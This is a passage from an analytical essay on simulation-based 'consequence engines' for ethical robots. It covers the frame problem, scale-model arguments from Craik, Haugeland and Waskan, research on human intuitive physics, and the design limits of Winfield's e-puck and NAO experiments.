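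Those few rules also make the robots easy to check. A model checker given the right property would reject the aggressive version, because that version prefers options that are worse for the human. But this would protect only the code the engineers had checked, and a hacker could change the line afterwards. Deductive ethical reasoners are no safer, because someone who can edit their rules can turn a prohibition into an obligation.

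### Explicit rules over learned predictions

Engineers wrote the simulators in all these robots by hand. Many newer robots predict with world models learned from data. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) describes systems that play out candidate actions in such a model, then rank them, reject some or filter out unsafe ones. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat prediction and evaluation as separate stages, so that an investigator can tell a wrong prediction from an unsafe choice.

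*Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, September 2026) applies explicit laws to the predictions of a learned world model. In the paper, a simulated robot arm pushed a cube across a 3 × 3 grid whose central cell was normally forbidden. The world model predicted the result of each push from a camera image, and small trained programs called probes extracted the cube's position from the prediction. Rules in defeasible deontic logic, a logic of duties that allows exceptions, then determined whether the push was legal.

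This logic can express more than the 2015 filter could. For example, it can express an exception that permits entry to the central cell when there is a green sign. It can also express a second duty that applies if the cube has entered the cell illegally, which is the duty to get it out. Standard deontic logic fails in cases like the second, as it did with the surgeon who ought to operate but doesn't.

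Waldner and colleagues compared three agents with the same world model and planner. The first ignored the law, the second discarded any push it predicted would be illegal, and the third gave each violation a penalty that enough progress could outweigh. The second agent stayed within the law in 64.7% of runs, 5.9 times as often as the first. It reached its goal in only 66% of runs, compared with 96% for the third. As in the shell game, the agents' behavior differed because of how they used the same kind of prediction.

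Most of the second agent's violations came from false facts, not from the logic. When Waldner and colleagues gave it the cube's true position, compliance rose to 93%. The learned model's average position error was 3.1 cm, nearly a quarter of a cell, and one error in ten was about half a cell or more. The duty to leave the forbidden cell came into force 129 times, and in 68 of those cases the cube wasn't in the cell. Adding a 4 cm safety margin around the cube raised compliance to 88.7%. The logic took 16.6 milliseconds per decision, while planning took 12.5 seconds per push.

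Even when the facts were correct, an engineer had to decide what the rule meant on the grid. A ban on entering a cell might apply to the cube's centre or to any part of the cube, and at every moment or only when the cube comes to rest. The researchers rescored the same runs for the ban alone, with the rule in the program unchanged. The second agent complied in 97.8% of the runs on the most lenient of these readings and in 65.5% on the strictest.

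Other recent work also keeps the rules explicit and tries to improve the facts they are applied to. *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control* (2026) takes safety rules in first-order logic as given and trains a model to recognise from camera images whether their conditions hold. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) cites consequence engines as forerunners and describes combining learned perception with logical rules in real time as an unfilled gap.

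*Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) objects to any design that assesses risk only after the prediction, and argues that risk should shape what the model represents. This is a good objection to designing the predictor and the judge in isolation, because the judge cannot rank an outcome that the predictor has left out. Wang and colleagues point out that a model may retain everything it needs to predict success at a task and still lose a fact needed to choose a safe action. Predicting and judging remain different jobs, but whoever builds the predictor has to know which facts the judge will use. In Waldner's experiment, the researchers locked the cube's rotation and trained no probe to detect it, so a law about which way the cube may face would have had no facts to apply to.

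## Why might a simulator escape the frame problem?

A reasoner that uses logic needs premises about what each action changes and what it leaves alone, but a child rearranging a doll's house does not. If she pushes the toy table against the wall, the cup on it moves too and the wallpaper keeps its colour, though nobody wrote down either result. The argument for simulation is that a physics simulator works like the doll's house, so side effects and non-effects come from the model itself. This argument is convincing for side effects, but a simulator handles non-effects about as well as modern logic does, and for much the same reason.

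### From the tide predictor to the scale model

In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that thinking relies on models. In his account, a person reasons by translating outside events into symbols, working from those symbols to others, and translating the result back, for example by building a bridge to the finished design. Machines can do this too. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers, combined oscillations of different frequencies into one that closely followed the tide's level. It looked nothing like the sea, but it had what Craik calls a similar "relation-structure", meaning that it worked in the same way as the tide in the respects under consideration.

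Craik suggested that brains do something similar. An organism with a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions could try out alternatives, pick the best and react to situations before they arise. This description fits the robots that Winfield's group built 71 years later almost unchanged.

The philosopher John Haugeland applied such models to the frame problem in *An Overview of the Frame Problem* (1987). As Lormand summarises it, Haugeland wondered how a reasoner keeps track of the side effects that matter without constantly checking for them. He suggested that people think at least partly in images, which behave like scale models. When somebody moves one part of a scale model, the side effects happen on their own. Lars-Erik Janlert made a related case for pictures in *The frame problem: Freedom or stability? With pictures we can have both*. Pictures are attractive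 because redrawing one part leaves the rest as it was.

McCarthy criticized both Janlert and Haugeland. He complained in his 1983 notes on an earlier paper by Janlert that Janlert, like almost all philosophers, did not see the value of formalisms with limited capability. McCarthy (1984) wrote to Haugeland about the "Overview" that AI researchers had tackled the problem in several ways, "none of which do you precisely describe". Lormand (1991), in *Framing the Frame Problem*, goes further and denies that Haugeland had found a deep difficulty for AI, arguing that nothing in his problem counts against the sleeping-dog strategy of updating only what an action changes.

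The philosopher Jonathan Waskan gave the scale-model argument its fullest form, first in *Intrinsic cognitive models* (2003) and then in the book *Models and Cognition* (2006). He restates it in *Applications of an Implementation Story for Non-sentential Models* (2010), using a distinction adapted from the psychologist Stephen Palmer. With an *extrinsic* representation, the consequences of each type of change must be entered separately beforehand. The reasoner can instead make the change in an *intrinsic* representation and read off the consequences.

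His example is a room with a doorway, a bucket and a ball. Everyone knows that if you put the bucket over the ball and slide the bucket through the doorway, the ball goes too. They also know what would happen if you used the bucket to throw the ball, and they can predict the effects of indefinitely many other changes. A system of rules would need an entry for each change, and each entry would need its own exceptions. For example, the ball stays behind if there is a hole in the floor or if somebody has fixed the ball in place. With a scale model, you can find out what happens to the ball just by sliding the bucket.

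Waskan thinks most human knowledge of this kind is tacit, in that people produce it when they need it rather than storing it. For example, people know that an airship could stop a flagpole from casting a shadow, though few have ever considered the question. He concludes that intrinsic models can deal with both the prediction of endless changes and the endless exceptions (the qualification problem).

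Neither a person nor a robot has a real bucket inside its head, so the argument also requires that a computer can hold an intrinsic model. Waskan offers the finite-element model, which engineers use to test designs, as proof that it can. The program divides an object into many small pieces and calculates how each one responds to loads and collisions. Once an engineer has built such a model, she can subject it to a change she never thought of while building it.

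### A cart, a box and a mug

Suppose that a robot pulls a cart across a room and through a doorway into a hall. A box stands on the cart, and a mug stands on the box. The robot should conclude that all three end up in the hall and that the walls keep their colour. (Dennett's first robot failed at a deadlier version of this task, with a bomb on the wagon.)

Using a successor-state axiom, which lists everything that can change a fluent, an engineer might write:

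In(x, Hall, Do(a, s)) ≡ [a = Pull ∧ (x = Cart ∨ On(x, Cart, s))] ∨ In(x, Hall, s)

In words, a thing is in the hall after an action if and only if it was already there, or the action was pulling the cart and the thing is the cart or stands on it. This assumes that no action takes anything out of the hall. Since the box stands on the cart, the robot can deduce that pulling the cart brings the box into the hall. A second axiom, for the colour of the walls, would include painting as the only action that changes it, so the robot can deduce that pulling the cart doesn't change the colour.

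The robot wrongly deduces that the mug is not in the hall, because the mug stands on the box and not on the cart. The engineer can correct this by defining a relation that covers whatever rests on the cart, directly or on top of other things. She may then remember that the box might be too tall for the doorway, that someone might have tied it to a radiator, or that it will slide off if the robot pulls too hard. These are all easy to write down, but she has to think of each one.

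A physics engine, which is a program that calculates how bodies move, stores each body's position, velocity, mass and shape, and how much friction its surface produces. It then advances in short time steps, for instance of 0.01 seconds. A simple engine does the following in each step:

1. It finds which bodies are touching.
2. It adds up the forces on each body: gravity, the robot's pull, and the forces wherever bodies touch.
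3. It updates each body's velocity: v ← v + (F/m)Δt.
4. It updates each body's position: x ← x + vΔt.

Say the doorway is 4 m ahead, the cart has a mass of 20 kg and freely turning wheels, the box has a mass of 5 kg, and the mug is light enough to ignore in the sums. The coefficient of friction is 0.3. If the robot pulls with a force of 50 newtons and the box keeps up with the cart, both accelerate at:

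50 / (20 + 5) = 2 m/s²

To keep up with the cart, the box needs a force of 5 × 2 = 10 newtons from friction. The surface can supply up to 0.3 × 5 × 9.8 = 14.7 newtons, so the box doesn't slip. Every step adds 0.02 m/s to the speed of the cart and the box. After 200 steps, or 2 seconds, they reach the doorway. The mug comes too, because the engine treats the contact between mug and box the same way as that between box and cart.

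If the robot pulls with 100 newtons, the box would have to accelerate at 4 m/s² to keep up with the cart. That takes 20 newtons of friction, but the surface can supply only 14.7. The box therefore accelerates at 14.7 / 5 = 2.94 m/s², while the cart accelerates at (100 − 14.7) / 20 ≈ 4.27 m/s². If the middle of the box starts half a metre from the cart's back edge, it reaches that edge after about 0.87 seconds. The cart has covered only 1.6 m by then, so the box drops off inside the room. This result comes from the same program as before, with only the size of the pull changed.

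| Result | With the axioms above | With the physics engine |
|---|---|---|
| The cart enters the hall | Follows from the location axiom | Follows from the pull |
| The box goes with it | Follows, because the axiom mentions things on the cart | Follows from friction |
| The mug goes too | Needs a further definition | Follows from friction |
| The box slides off if the robot pulls hard | Needs a further axiom | Follows from the limit on friction |
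| The walls keep their colour | Follows, because the colour axiom mentions only painting | Follows, because no step changes the colour |

### The rules inside the model

In a doll's house, a toy cup moves because a toy table physically carries it, but a simulated mug moves because a programmer wrote instructions for calculating contact forces. Many philosophers have concluded that a model inside a computer is just another set of sentences and rules, in which case it should have the same problems as logic.

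The last row of the table supports them. The physics engine keeps the walls the same colour because nothing in the program overwrites that entry, which is the sleeping-dog strategy again. Many physics engines also skip any body at rest until something disturbs it. The simulator has no advantage over successor-state axioms on the representational frame problem, since neither needs a separate statement for each non-effect. A simulator also carries its whole state from each step to the next, so it doesn't have to prove one fact at a time that the hole is still open or the box still on the cart. But Thielscher's fluent calculus does much the same within logic.

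Waskan replies that people who see only rules are looking at the wrong level of description. A computer is a collection of switches at one level, a store of numbered memory cells at a higher one, and a system that applies rules to symbols at a level above that. A property present at one level is often absent at another. He accepts that a finite-element model is extrinsic at the level of coordinates and update rules, where programmers have to supply everything explicitly. But at the higher level it is a model of a bucket and a ball, and no rule at either level covers what happens to the ball when the bucket slides through the door.

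The philosopher Mark Jago is unconvinced in his review *Models and Cognition, by Jonathan A. Waskan*. Programmers build simulations from code, so Jago asks whether, if simulations are a good analogy for thought, the code isn't an equally good analogy for a language of thought, the sentence-like medium that Waskan wants to replace. Jago also notes that the book leaves out workable solutions that logicians had found by then, including successor-state axioms, the fluent calculus and the event calculus, so he cannot tell which frame problem Waskan means.

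Waskan's reply is right to focus on how much a robot's builder has to write. Whether the finished program "really" contains sentences makes no difference to her. But a logician can make the same reply. The location axiom applies to any x, so it has no separate entry for the box. An engineer could go further and write Newton's laws as axioms, then have a theorem prover derive the position of every body at every step. The prover could then derive that the mug reaches the hall without using an axiom specific to the mug. Waskan compares his models with rules that each list their own starting conditions, changes, exceptions and consequences, which is a poor way to use logic.

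The laws of motion therefore deal with the mug because they apply to every body in every arrangement. A physics engine applies those laws far faster than a theorem prover, which matters when a robot has half a second to simulate 30 actions. This speed gives simulation a clear practical advantage on the ramification problem, as long as the laws cover the indirect effects.

The simulator also shares the main weakness of successor-state axioms, which is that they assume the engineer knows every possible cause of a change. Lormand calls such axioms "hugely and implausibly bold", and a physics engine relies on an equally bold assumption, though no programmer has to write it down. Only the forces added up in the second step can move the simulated box. If the programmer has not included passers-by, the engine will still predict a precise position for the box in the hall, even though a passer-by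 might lift it off the cart.

### Exceptions that the model doesn't contain

Waskan's claim about the qualification problem is partly right. If the robot gives the simulated bucket a hole, the ball can fall through it even if the engineer wrote no rule about buckets with holes. In the cart example, the engine likewise produced an exception to "the box goes where the cart goes" that the axioms didn't cover. These exceptions follow from shapes and forces, so the engineer didn't have to list them.

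However, the robot can only model the hole if it already knows about it. If it assumes the bucket is sound, it will predict that the ball comes along, and nothing in the simulation will prompt it to check. Other exceptions are not mechanical, since somebody may shut the door on the cart or ask the robot to stop. Default rules don't detect these exceptions either, but they mark their conclusions as provisional, which a simulator doesn't do for a predicted path unless its designers add that feature.

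Craik wrote that any working model is an analogy and must break down somewhere, because it lacks some properties of the real process or has extra ones.

Waskan coined the word *exduction* for reasoning with intrinsic models, and he argues that it shares a strength with deduction. If the model is accurate, the conclusion must be too, so a false conclusion proves that something in the model was wrong. This would give simulations the same guarantee as Bringsjord's proofs. But the guarantee holds only approximately for a physics engine, because time steps introduce errors that proofs don't have. In the first run with the cart, the update rules put it at 4.02 m after 2 seconds instead of the exact 4 m, a harmless error in this case.

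Simulation relieves only part of the relevance problem. Dennett's R2D1 was destroyed while listing facts to ignore. A physics engine can ignore the colour of the walls without listing it, because a programmer either left the colour out of the model or gave it no part in the calculation. A programmer must still decide what to include, since the laws of motion determine only what happens to the things in the model. Waskan concedes that his solution creates problems of its own, but considers them far more tractable.

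### When simulation is the wrong tool

Even for purely physical questions, running a model can be a bad way to find the answer. Davis and Marcus (2016), in *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Automated Reasoning*, argue that simulation can often play at most a limited role in the kind of high-level physical reasoning that AI needs. Ernest Davis is a computer scientist and Gary Marcus a psychologist, both at New York University. They discuss twelve features of physical problems that make simulation difficult. It works best, according to Davis and Marcus, under four conditions:

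- The task is to predict what will happen.
- Complete information is available.
- There is a reasonably good theory of how the system behaves.
- The range of sizes and times involved is not extreme.

The e-puck experiments met all four conditions, with a few tracked and predictable robots in a small arena. Their success is therefore weak evidence that the approach would work on a street, where a robot would lack at least the second and third conditions.

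Simulation runs into trouble when information is incomplete. Suppose the robot pulls the cart with 50 newtons but doesn't know the mass of the box, m. A physics engine needs a number for m before it can take its first step. The robot could run the simulation for several guesses, but the values in between would remain untested. Algebra can cover every mass at once. If the box keeps up with the cart, its acceleration is 50 / (20 + m), which is always less than 50 / 20 = 2.5 m/s². Friction can accelerate the box at up to 0.3 × 9.8 = 2.94 m/s², whatever its mass, so the box stays on the cart.

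In other cases the answer follows immediately from a general rule. If the box is shut, undamaged and full of marbles, and the cart bumps over a doorsill, the marbles will stay inside, because solid things don't leave a closed container unless it opens or breaks. To simulate this, the robot would need the position of every marble and would have to calculate thousands of small collisions. The result would show only that the marbles stay inside when they start in that arrangement.

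One simulation cannot express the general rule, either. Waskan accepts that a scale model by itself always represents a particular, concrete object and can barely represent a general category such as triangularity. He thinks people overcome this by using other mental resources alongside their models. A robot might do the same. If a locked fence surrounds the hole, the robot could rule out a fall with a one-line deduction and run simulations only for people who are in danger.

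### Do people have a physics engine in their heads?

People handle carts and boxes without any apparent trouble from the frame problem. If they do so by running simulations, that would be good evidence that simulation can work on a much larger scale than a robot arena. Psychologists disagree about whether people use simulations for this.

Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013), in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, propose that people use an "intuitive physics engine" to judge at a glance whether a stack of dishes will topple or a branch will bear a child's weight. This engine is similar to the programs that move objects in video games, but it is approximate and probabilistic. Hamrick (2016), in *Inferring Mass In Complex Scenes*, explains that it is approximate because it estimates the results of Newton's equations step by step instead of solving them exactly. It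 is probabilistic because its runs differ, reflecting noisy perception and incomplete knowledge of the scene. Someone judging the dishes would in effect run several simulations from slightly different starting positions and see how often the stack fell.

Battaglia and colleagues report that this one model fits data from five different perceptual tasks and reproduces several human illusions and biases. The range is impressive because a model tuned to a single task could fit it for uninteresting reasons. Simulation may help with more than prediction. In Hamrick's example, a person who sees a forklift about to tip over can infer that its load is heavy, since it would probably have stayed upright with a lighter load.

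Davis and Marcus (2015), in *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Cognitive Models*, argue that such theories are both too weak and too strong. They call the theories too weak because people do a lot of physical reasoning, as in the box of marbles example, that simulation could do only very inefficiently or not at all. They call them too strong because people make large, systematic errors that an accurate simulator would not make.

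Davis and three psychologists then found that people commit the *conjunction fallacy* when they reason about physical scenes, an error that is especially awkward for simulation. The fallacy is to rate two events together as more probable than one of them alone. It is common in verbal puzzles, but some philosophers and cognitive scientists had expected intuitive physics to be free of such flaws. The team first reported the error in *Limits on the Use of Simulation in Physical Reasoning* (2019) and examined it more closely in *Broken Physics* (Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues, 2020). In the later study, they showed people videos of physical scenes and asked for the probability either of a single event or of two events together. In the first experiment, with 60 participants, people consistently rated the pair as more likely than the single event in the same scene. A second experiment, with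 180 participants, extended the result and tested other explanations for it.

Counting simulated runs shows why this is awkward. Suppose a person imagines a scene 100 times, and a ball falls into a hole in 35 of those runs. The ball can both hit a block and fall into the hole in at most those 35 runs. If she imagined a fresh set of runs for each question, chance might occasionally make the combined outcome more frequent, but not consistently. People who make this error are not simply counting the outcomes of complete simulations.

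The two findings differ in breadth. Battaglia's group fitted five tasks with one model, while the first conjunction experiments used only two objects that interacted in a regular way. *A Generalization Test of Conjunction Errors in Physical Reasoning* reports tests of several new set-ups, only some of which produced the error. Molnár, Fiser and Koblinger (2026), in *The conjunction fallacy in perception*, describe the fallacy's cognitive roots as still unclear. They are studying it with simple, tightly controlled images because most experiments have relied on ambiguous stories. People may also simulate in some tasks and not in others. *Different Physical Intuitions Between Tasks, Not Domains* contrasts people's skill at stacking dishes in a drying rack with their trouble explaining how gravity works in basic situations.

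Bass (2022) offers a way to reconcile the conjunction errors with simulation. Simulating a whole scene takes a lot of computation, so people may simulate only the parts they consider relevant. A question that mentions the block could then lead someone to simulate it, while a question about the hole alone could lead them to leave the block out. They would be comparing the results of two different models, so the pair of events could come out as more probable than one of them alone. *Efficient Partial Simulation*, a workshop version of this work, reports that the idea accounts for the conjunction errors quantitatively.

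If people simulate in this way, they cope with a crowded world by leaving most of it out of the model. They must decide what to leave out before the simulation starts, and they cannot use the laws of motion to decide.

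## Which choices about relevance does the designer still make?

A robot's simulator also leaves out most of the world. Its designer decides in advance which objects it contains, which outcomes count as harm, which actions it tests and how far ahead it predicts. She does not have to foresee how the objects will be arranged when the robot encounters them, because the simulator starts from their current positions. This saves her a lot of work, though less than Winfield has claimed.

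### Hazards that nobody listed

In his 2014 chapter, Winfield claims that internal modelling "circumvents the need for exhaustive hazards analysis" because the robot models hazards while it is running, instead of relying on the usual list made in advance. He writes that the robot can, in principle, respond safely to new hazards in unfamiliar surroundings.

His simplest example supports him. A robot has a wall on its left and a deep hole straight ahead, and its evaluation rule treats every collision as unsafe. In the simulator, the robot hits the wall if it goes left. If it goes straight ahead, it falls into the hole and hits the bottom, which the physics engine also registers as a collision. Going right and standing still are both safe, so the robot goes right, towards its destination. The designer didn't need to write a separate rule about holes, and the collision rule would also keep the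 robot out of a ditch or a stairwell, provided they were in the simulator.

Winfield says the claim holds only if the robot can perceive the hazard and can use its internal model to test how its actions would interact with the hazard. He adds in a footnote that the robot does have prior knowledge, because its physics engine contains the laws it uses to predict physical interactions. In an interview with the electronics magazine Elektor, he similarly said that the robot should cope with unknown situations if it can sense the world well enough and copy what it senses accurately into its model.

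The robot can miss hazards that its sensors don't detect or its simulator doesn't model. A robot without a gas sensor cannot perceive a gas leak. A robot with a camera can see a hotplate, but a physics engine that calculates only contact forces will predict that a hand resting on it will not be harmed. To find out which hazards the robot would miss, the designer has to go through the hazards it might meet, which is the analysis that the simulator was supposed to make unnecessary. Her list can be much shorter than a conventional one, because she can list kinds of hazard without working through every situation in which each might occur.

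The e-puck's engine and the NAO's layer only predicted who would reach a danger that the experimenters had already labelled, so the experiments did not test the claim about unknown hazards.

### Seven choices in the robots that were built

The table lists the main choices the designers made in the e-puck and NAO experiments, their reasons, and a hypothetical case that each choice would miss.

| Choice | What the designers used | Why | A case it would miss |
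|---|---|---|---|
| Objects tracked | Robots wearing reflective markers; in the corridor, only those inside the attention area | An outside tracking system replaced the robot's own sensing, and simulating fewer robots saved time | A ball rolling across the floor without a marker |
| What counts as a hazard | E-pucks: the marked square, or another robot within 22 cm. NAO: closeness to one table | Simple to check and adjust | A wet patch on the floor |
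| Candidate actions | E-pucks: driving to one of 30 points, or 18 in the corridor. NAO: walking to one of up to five places | Each extra action takes time to simulate | Calling out a warning |
| Model of the human | Moves in a straight line and reacts to obstacles as the proxy robots did | The designers had programmed the proxies | A person who steps around the robot and carries on |
| Look-ahead time | E-pucks: 10 s, or 7.5 to 15 s in the corridor. NAO: until both robots stop | Longer runs cost more and accumulate errors | A person 10 s from the hole when the robot needs 15 s to reach her |
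| Refresh rate | E-pucks: twice a second. NAO: about once a second | The engine has to simulate every action before it starts again | A person who suddenly turns towards a hole beside her |
| Fidelity | E-pucks: an existing robot simulator. NAO: straight lines, no physics | Enough detail to tell the actions apart in the time available | A robot that slips or falls over |

Faster computers would help with some of these choices, since the engine could try more actions, refresh more often and use a more detailed simulator. *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots* describes how the experimenters built the simulator as a network service so that several computers could share the work. But no amount of computing power would give the engine the knowledge that a wet patch is dangerous, or that a person may step around a robot.

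In the corridor experiment, the designers chose the size of the robot's attention area by trial and error in simulation. They gave it less reach behind than in front, modelled on how many prey animals attend to their surroundings. This shape suited the corridor because the other e-pucks drove at 0.06 to 0.08 m/s and the robot with the engine could drive at 0.1 m/s. None of them could catch it from behind while it kept going at full speed, but in another setting something faster, such as a cyclist, could.

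The 22 cm safety distance also depended on the corridor, because if the limit had been too large, the robot could not have passed between the others without breaking it. A preliminary study found that 20 cm was just below the largest distance that worked with that corridor width and number of robots. The experimenters also did not count walls as obstacles when they measured danger. These decisions are sensible for an experiment, but they mean that the definition of danger depended partly on what the robot could achieve. In a narrower corridor, the designers would have had to choose a smaller distance or accept that the robot couldn't get through.

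A single threshold can determine whether a rescue is possible. In the journal version of Vanderelst and Winfield's NAO paper, the rescuer treats the proxy human as stationary if it moves at less than 0.005 m/s, and then evaluates only the two tables as destinations. The preprint gives this threshold as 0.05 m/s, which must be a slip, because the proxy human never walked faster than about 0.03 m/s. With that threshold, the rescuer would always have treated the proxy human as stationary and would never have evaluated standing in its way.

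The journal version also lists the NAO layer's assumptions about a person's path, safety, reaction to an obstacle and wish to be obeyed. The list omits any expectations the person might have about the robot. In Robohub's *The pedestrian experiment* (2018), Winfield writes that in almost all of his experiments up to then, only one robot had an internal model. But people anticipate what a robot will do, and someone who expects it to give way may keep walking.

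### A board over the hole

Suppose a workman lays a strong board over the hole before the person arrives, so she can walk straight across. The e-puck's simulator still contains an open hole, because Winfield and colleagues programmed the robot's world model in advance.

With the danger scores from the original hole scene, the engine's predictions for the person compare with reality as follows, if the board is wide enough for both of them:

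| Robot's move | Predicted danger to person | Actual danger to person |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 10 | 0 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 0 |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 10 | 0 |

The evaluation rule selects the move with the lowest predicted danger to her, so the robot goes right, the only one of the four moves that could hurt her, and bumps into her. The simulator has calculated correctly from what it was given, and the rule has worked as its designers intended.

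Refreshing the model doesn't correct the error. If the engine first predicts the fall 10 seconds ahead and runs twice a second, it runs 20 more times before she reaches the board. Each time, it updates her position and the robot's but still models the hole as open, so it predicts the fall again.

The deductive robot in the earlier examples would have handled a covered hole better than the e-puck. It had a fluent for whether the hole was open, so a report that somebody had covered it would have been enough to change its conclusion. The e-puck's simulator had no way to use such a report. A programmer could easily add one, but she would first have to realise that a board might cover the hole.

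A better solution might be to use a depth camera to measure the shape of the floor and rebuild the world model in each cycle. The camera would detect a flat surface where the hole used to be, the simulated person would walk across, and the robot would leave her alone, even if nobody had programmed in anything about boards. Winfield's claim about unforeseen hazards and changes is strongest in cases like this.

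If the workman used cardboard instead, it may look just as flat to the camera, so the robot would leave her alone and she would fall through. A finite-element model could predict that the cardboard will give way, but only if the robot knows the cardboard's thickness and stiffness and the person's weight. A camera above the floor can't measure the thickness of something lying flat across a hole, so the robot can't test this hazard in its model even though it can perceive the covering.

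The designer could make the robot treat any covered hole as open unless somebody confirms that the cover is safe, but it would then block people from walking on safe covers. If she makes it treat flat surfaces as safe, it will sometimes let people walk onto weak ones. Either policy may be reasonable, depending on how common weak covers are and how much harm the robot does when it blocks someone, but the simulation doesn't determine which policy the robot follows.

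### Detail, speed and the limits of refreshing

A more detailed simulator could include more of what matters, such as bending boards and slipping feet, but would take longer to run. Winfield cites ECCE-Robot, a humanoid built to imitate human anatomy, whose internal model ran at about a quarter of real-time speed on a workstation. At that speed, looking 10 seconds ahead takes about 40 seconds. The e-pucks' simulator covered the same period in one sixtieth of a second, about 2,400 times as fast.

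Winfield suggests a simulator with variable fidelity, which would use more detail when the robot perceives a greater hazard. This could save a lot of computing, but the robot would have to recognise the hazard before it ran the detailed simulation. If only the detailed simulation would reveal the danger, as with the weak board, nothing would prompt the robot to run it.

He also considers running the engine only when it is needed, for example when a nearby object starts to move. That trigger would fail in his own first example, where the wall and the hole are stationary and only the robot moves. The robots his group built avoided this problem by running the engine continuously. He also suggests slowing the robot down when it senses a moving object, which would give the engine more time without requiring it to ignore anything else.

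More detail does not always bring a simulator closer to reality, either. *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots* reports that the experimenters adjusted the simulated infrared sensors until the simulated e-pucks turned away from walls and other robots as the physical ones did. With those settings, simulated robots sometimes got stuck on walls, and the experimenters could not find settings that prevented this and still produced the right paths. Getting stuck spoiled 10 to 20% of the simulation-only experiments, and the experimenters discarded those runs. In the physical experiments, small irregularities in measurement and movement kept the problem from mattering. The designers had to choose which features of the physical robots to reproduce in the simulator, and they chose the paths because the engine needed to predict them.

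Refreshing the simulation often keeps some errors small, as it did in the e-puck rescues. If the real robot drives at 0.1 m/s and the simulated one drives 10% faster, the predicted position is off by 1 cm after one second and 10 cm after 10 seconds.

Refreshing does not correct an error that the engine reloads every time, such as the motion-capture system's 3° misalignment with the arena. At 1 m from the centre of the rotation, this puts a wall about 5 cm out of place:

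1 m × sin 3° ≈ 0.05 m

Refreshing does not correct the errors about the wall or the open hole under the board in the next cycle, nor does it correct a wrong assumption about how people behave. If someone walking at 1 m/s turns towards a hole 30 cm away just after a refresh, she reaches its edge in 0.3 seconds, before the e-puck's engine has run again, so her new position arrives too late to help her.

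Looking further ahead would give the robot more warning, but a robot that looks too far ahead finds no safe action. The corridor paper suggests giving later dangers less weight instead of ignoring everything beyond a fixed limit. If the engine reduced a danger's score by 10% for every second until it occurs, a fatal fall 10 seconds away would count as 10 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 3.5, slightly less than the 4 for bumping into someone now. The robot would therefore wait before intervening, which might give the person time to notice the hole or leave the robot too little time to reach her. The discount is thus as much a choice about relevance as the fixed limit.

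### Too many actions to try

The e-pucks' engine simulated each action as if the robot would stick to it for the whole look-ahead time. In reality, the robot could change its mind every half second. To consider even one change of plan, the engine would need to combine each of its 30 destinations with each possible next destination, making 30 × 30 = 900 plans. At 10 seconds each, run separately, they would take:

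(900 × 10 s) / 600 = 15 s

By then, the proxy human would have driven another metre. Thirty computers could do it in half a second, but adding a second change of plan would take 900. The corridor paper calls this an unsolved problem and suggests random sampling as one possible approach.

A robot with an arm has the same difficulty even without changes of plan. If the arm has seven joints and the designer allows five positions for each, there are 5⁷ = 78,125 poses. Simulating each for 10 seconds at the speed of the e-pucks' simulator would take almost 22 minutes. In their preprint, Vanderelst and Winfield acknowledge that the challenge is to sample such a space intelligently, and they propose using the predicted outcomes to guide the search. For example, if the simulation predicts that opening a door will hit someone behind it, the robot could look for options that avoid this, such as warning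 her first.

This is more efficient than trying poses at random, but it works only if the robot's options include warnings, which no search through arm positions will produce. Vanderelst and Winfield also suggest that a robot in a factory should always consider stopping people who approach dangerous equipment. This is good advice, but it relies on a person already knowing what is dangerous in factories.

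### Simulating an outcome or looking it up

A robot can predict an action's outcome by simulating the action or by using stored associations, such as a table that lists the result of each action in each situation. Vanderelst and Winfield classify prediction methods by whether they use association or simulation and by how much detail they provide. They expect association to need less computing, but think simulation has the advantage of being able to give correct predictions for situations the robot has never encountered.

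The difference in what the designer has to supply can be very large. Imagine a floor divided into 30 squares, with a robot, a person and a hole. The person can face in eight directions, and the robot can drive to any square. A complete table would need an entry for every combination:

30 (hole) × 30 (robot) × 30 (person) × 8 (directions) × 30 (actions) = 6,480,000

A simulator needs the current positions and the rules for movement. If the hole moves to another square and the robot detects this, the designer doesn't need to add anything. This is the best argument for Winfield's claim about hazard analysis, because a fixed model can predict the outcomes of millions of arrangements that nobody has tried, as long as the model includes the objects in them.

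The contrast is weaker when the associations are learned. A neural network can also give correct answers for inputs outside its training data, particularly if they resemble the training examples. The learned world models in recent robots are hard to classify as either simulation or association, since they simulate actions step by step but get their rules from stored examples. Simulation can also be wrong about new cases. The NAO's layer could extrapolate a straight path from anywhere on the floor, but it would be wrong about anyone who took a curved one.

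Vanderelst and Winfield's example of a practical use for their layer doesn't need simulation. In this example, taken from Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson, a robot reminds a patient to take her medicine. If she refuses, the robot accepts her decision as long as the benefit of the medicine and the harm of missing it are both below a set level. The robot would ask a health worker or consult a database to predict the benefit and the harm. This is a sensible design, but it means the health worker has done the hazard analysis in advance.

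### Can the engine make a robot less safe?

Winfield's argument that a robot with a consequence engine cannot be less safe than the same robot without one assumes that the engine only removes actions from the controller's choices. The argument is valid if every action the controller might choose is safe, because whatever remains will also be safe. But then the robot doesn't need the engine to keep it out of danger. Winfield also allows for a controller that is only as safe as its design permits, and there the argument fails, because the engine can remove a safe action and leave the controller to choose a worse one. Suppose a robot would have driven straight across the sound board. The engine rejects that route because its model includes a hole there, so the robot goes left, where there is broken glass that its sensors missed.

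The engine might also reject every possible action. Winfield proposes that the engine should then offer the least unsafe options, which again depends on how well it ranks them. Stopping is not always safe, for instance if a forklift is coming up behind the robot.

The argument is weaker when the robot is supposed to protect someone else. In the hole scene, the engine formally only removes actions, but it removes three out of four, which effectively determines what the robot does. If the person was about to stop by herself, the robot's collision with her is the only harm she suffers. The argument doesn't fit the later NAO layer even formally, because that layer overrides the controller's destination and can send the robot to points on the person's path that were never part of its task.

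Winfield attributes some mistakes to imperfect sensors and says that these mistakes don't count against internal modelling, since every robot and animal has imperfect sensors. That is a fair defence if the engine merely fails to prevent an accident that would have happened anyway, but not if the engine causes a collision, because a robot with the same poor sensors and no engine would not have approached the person.

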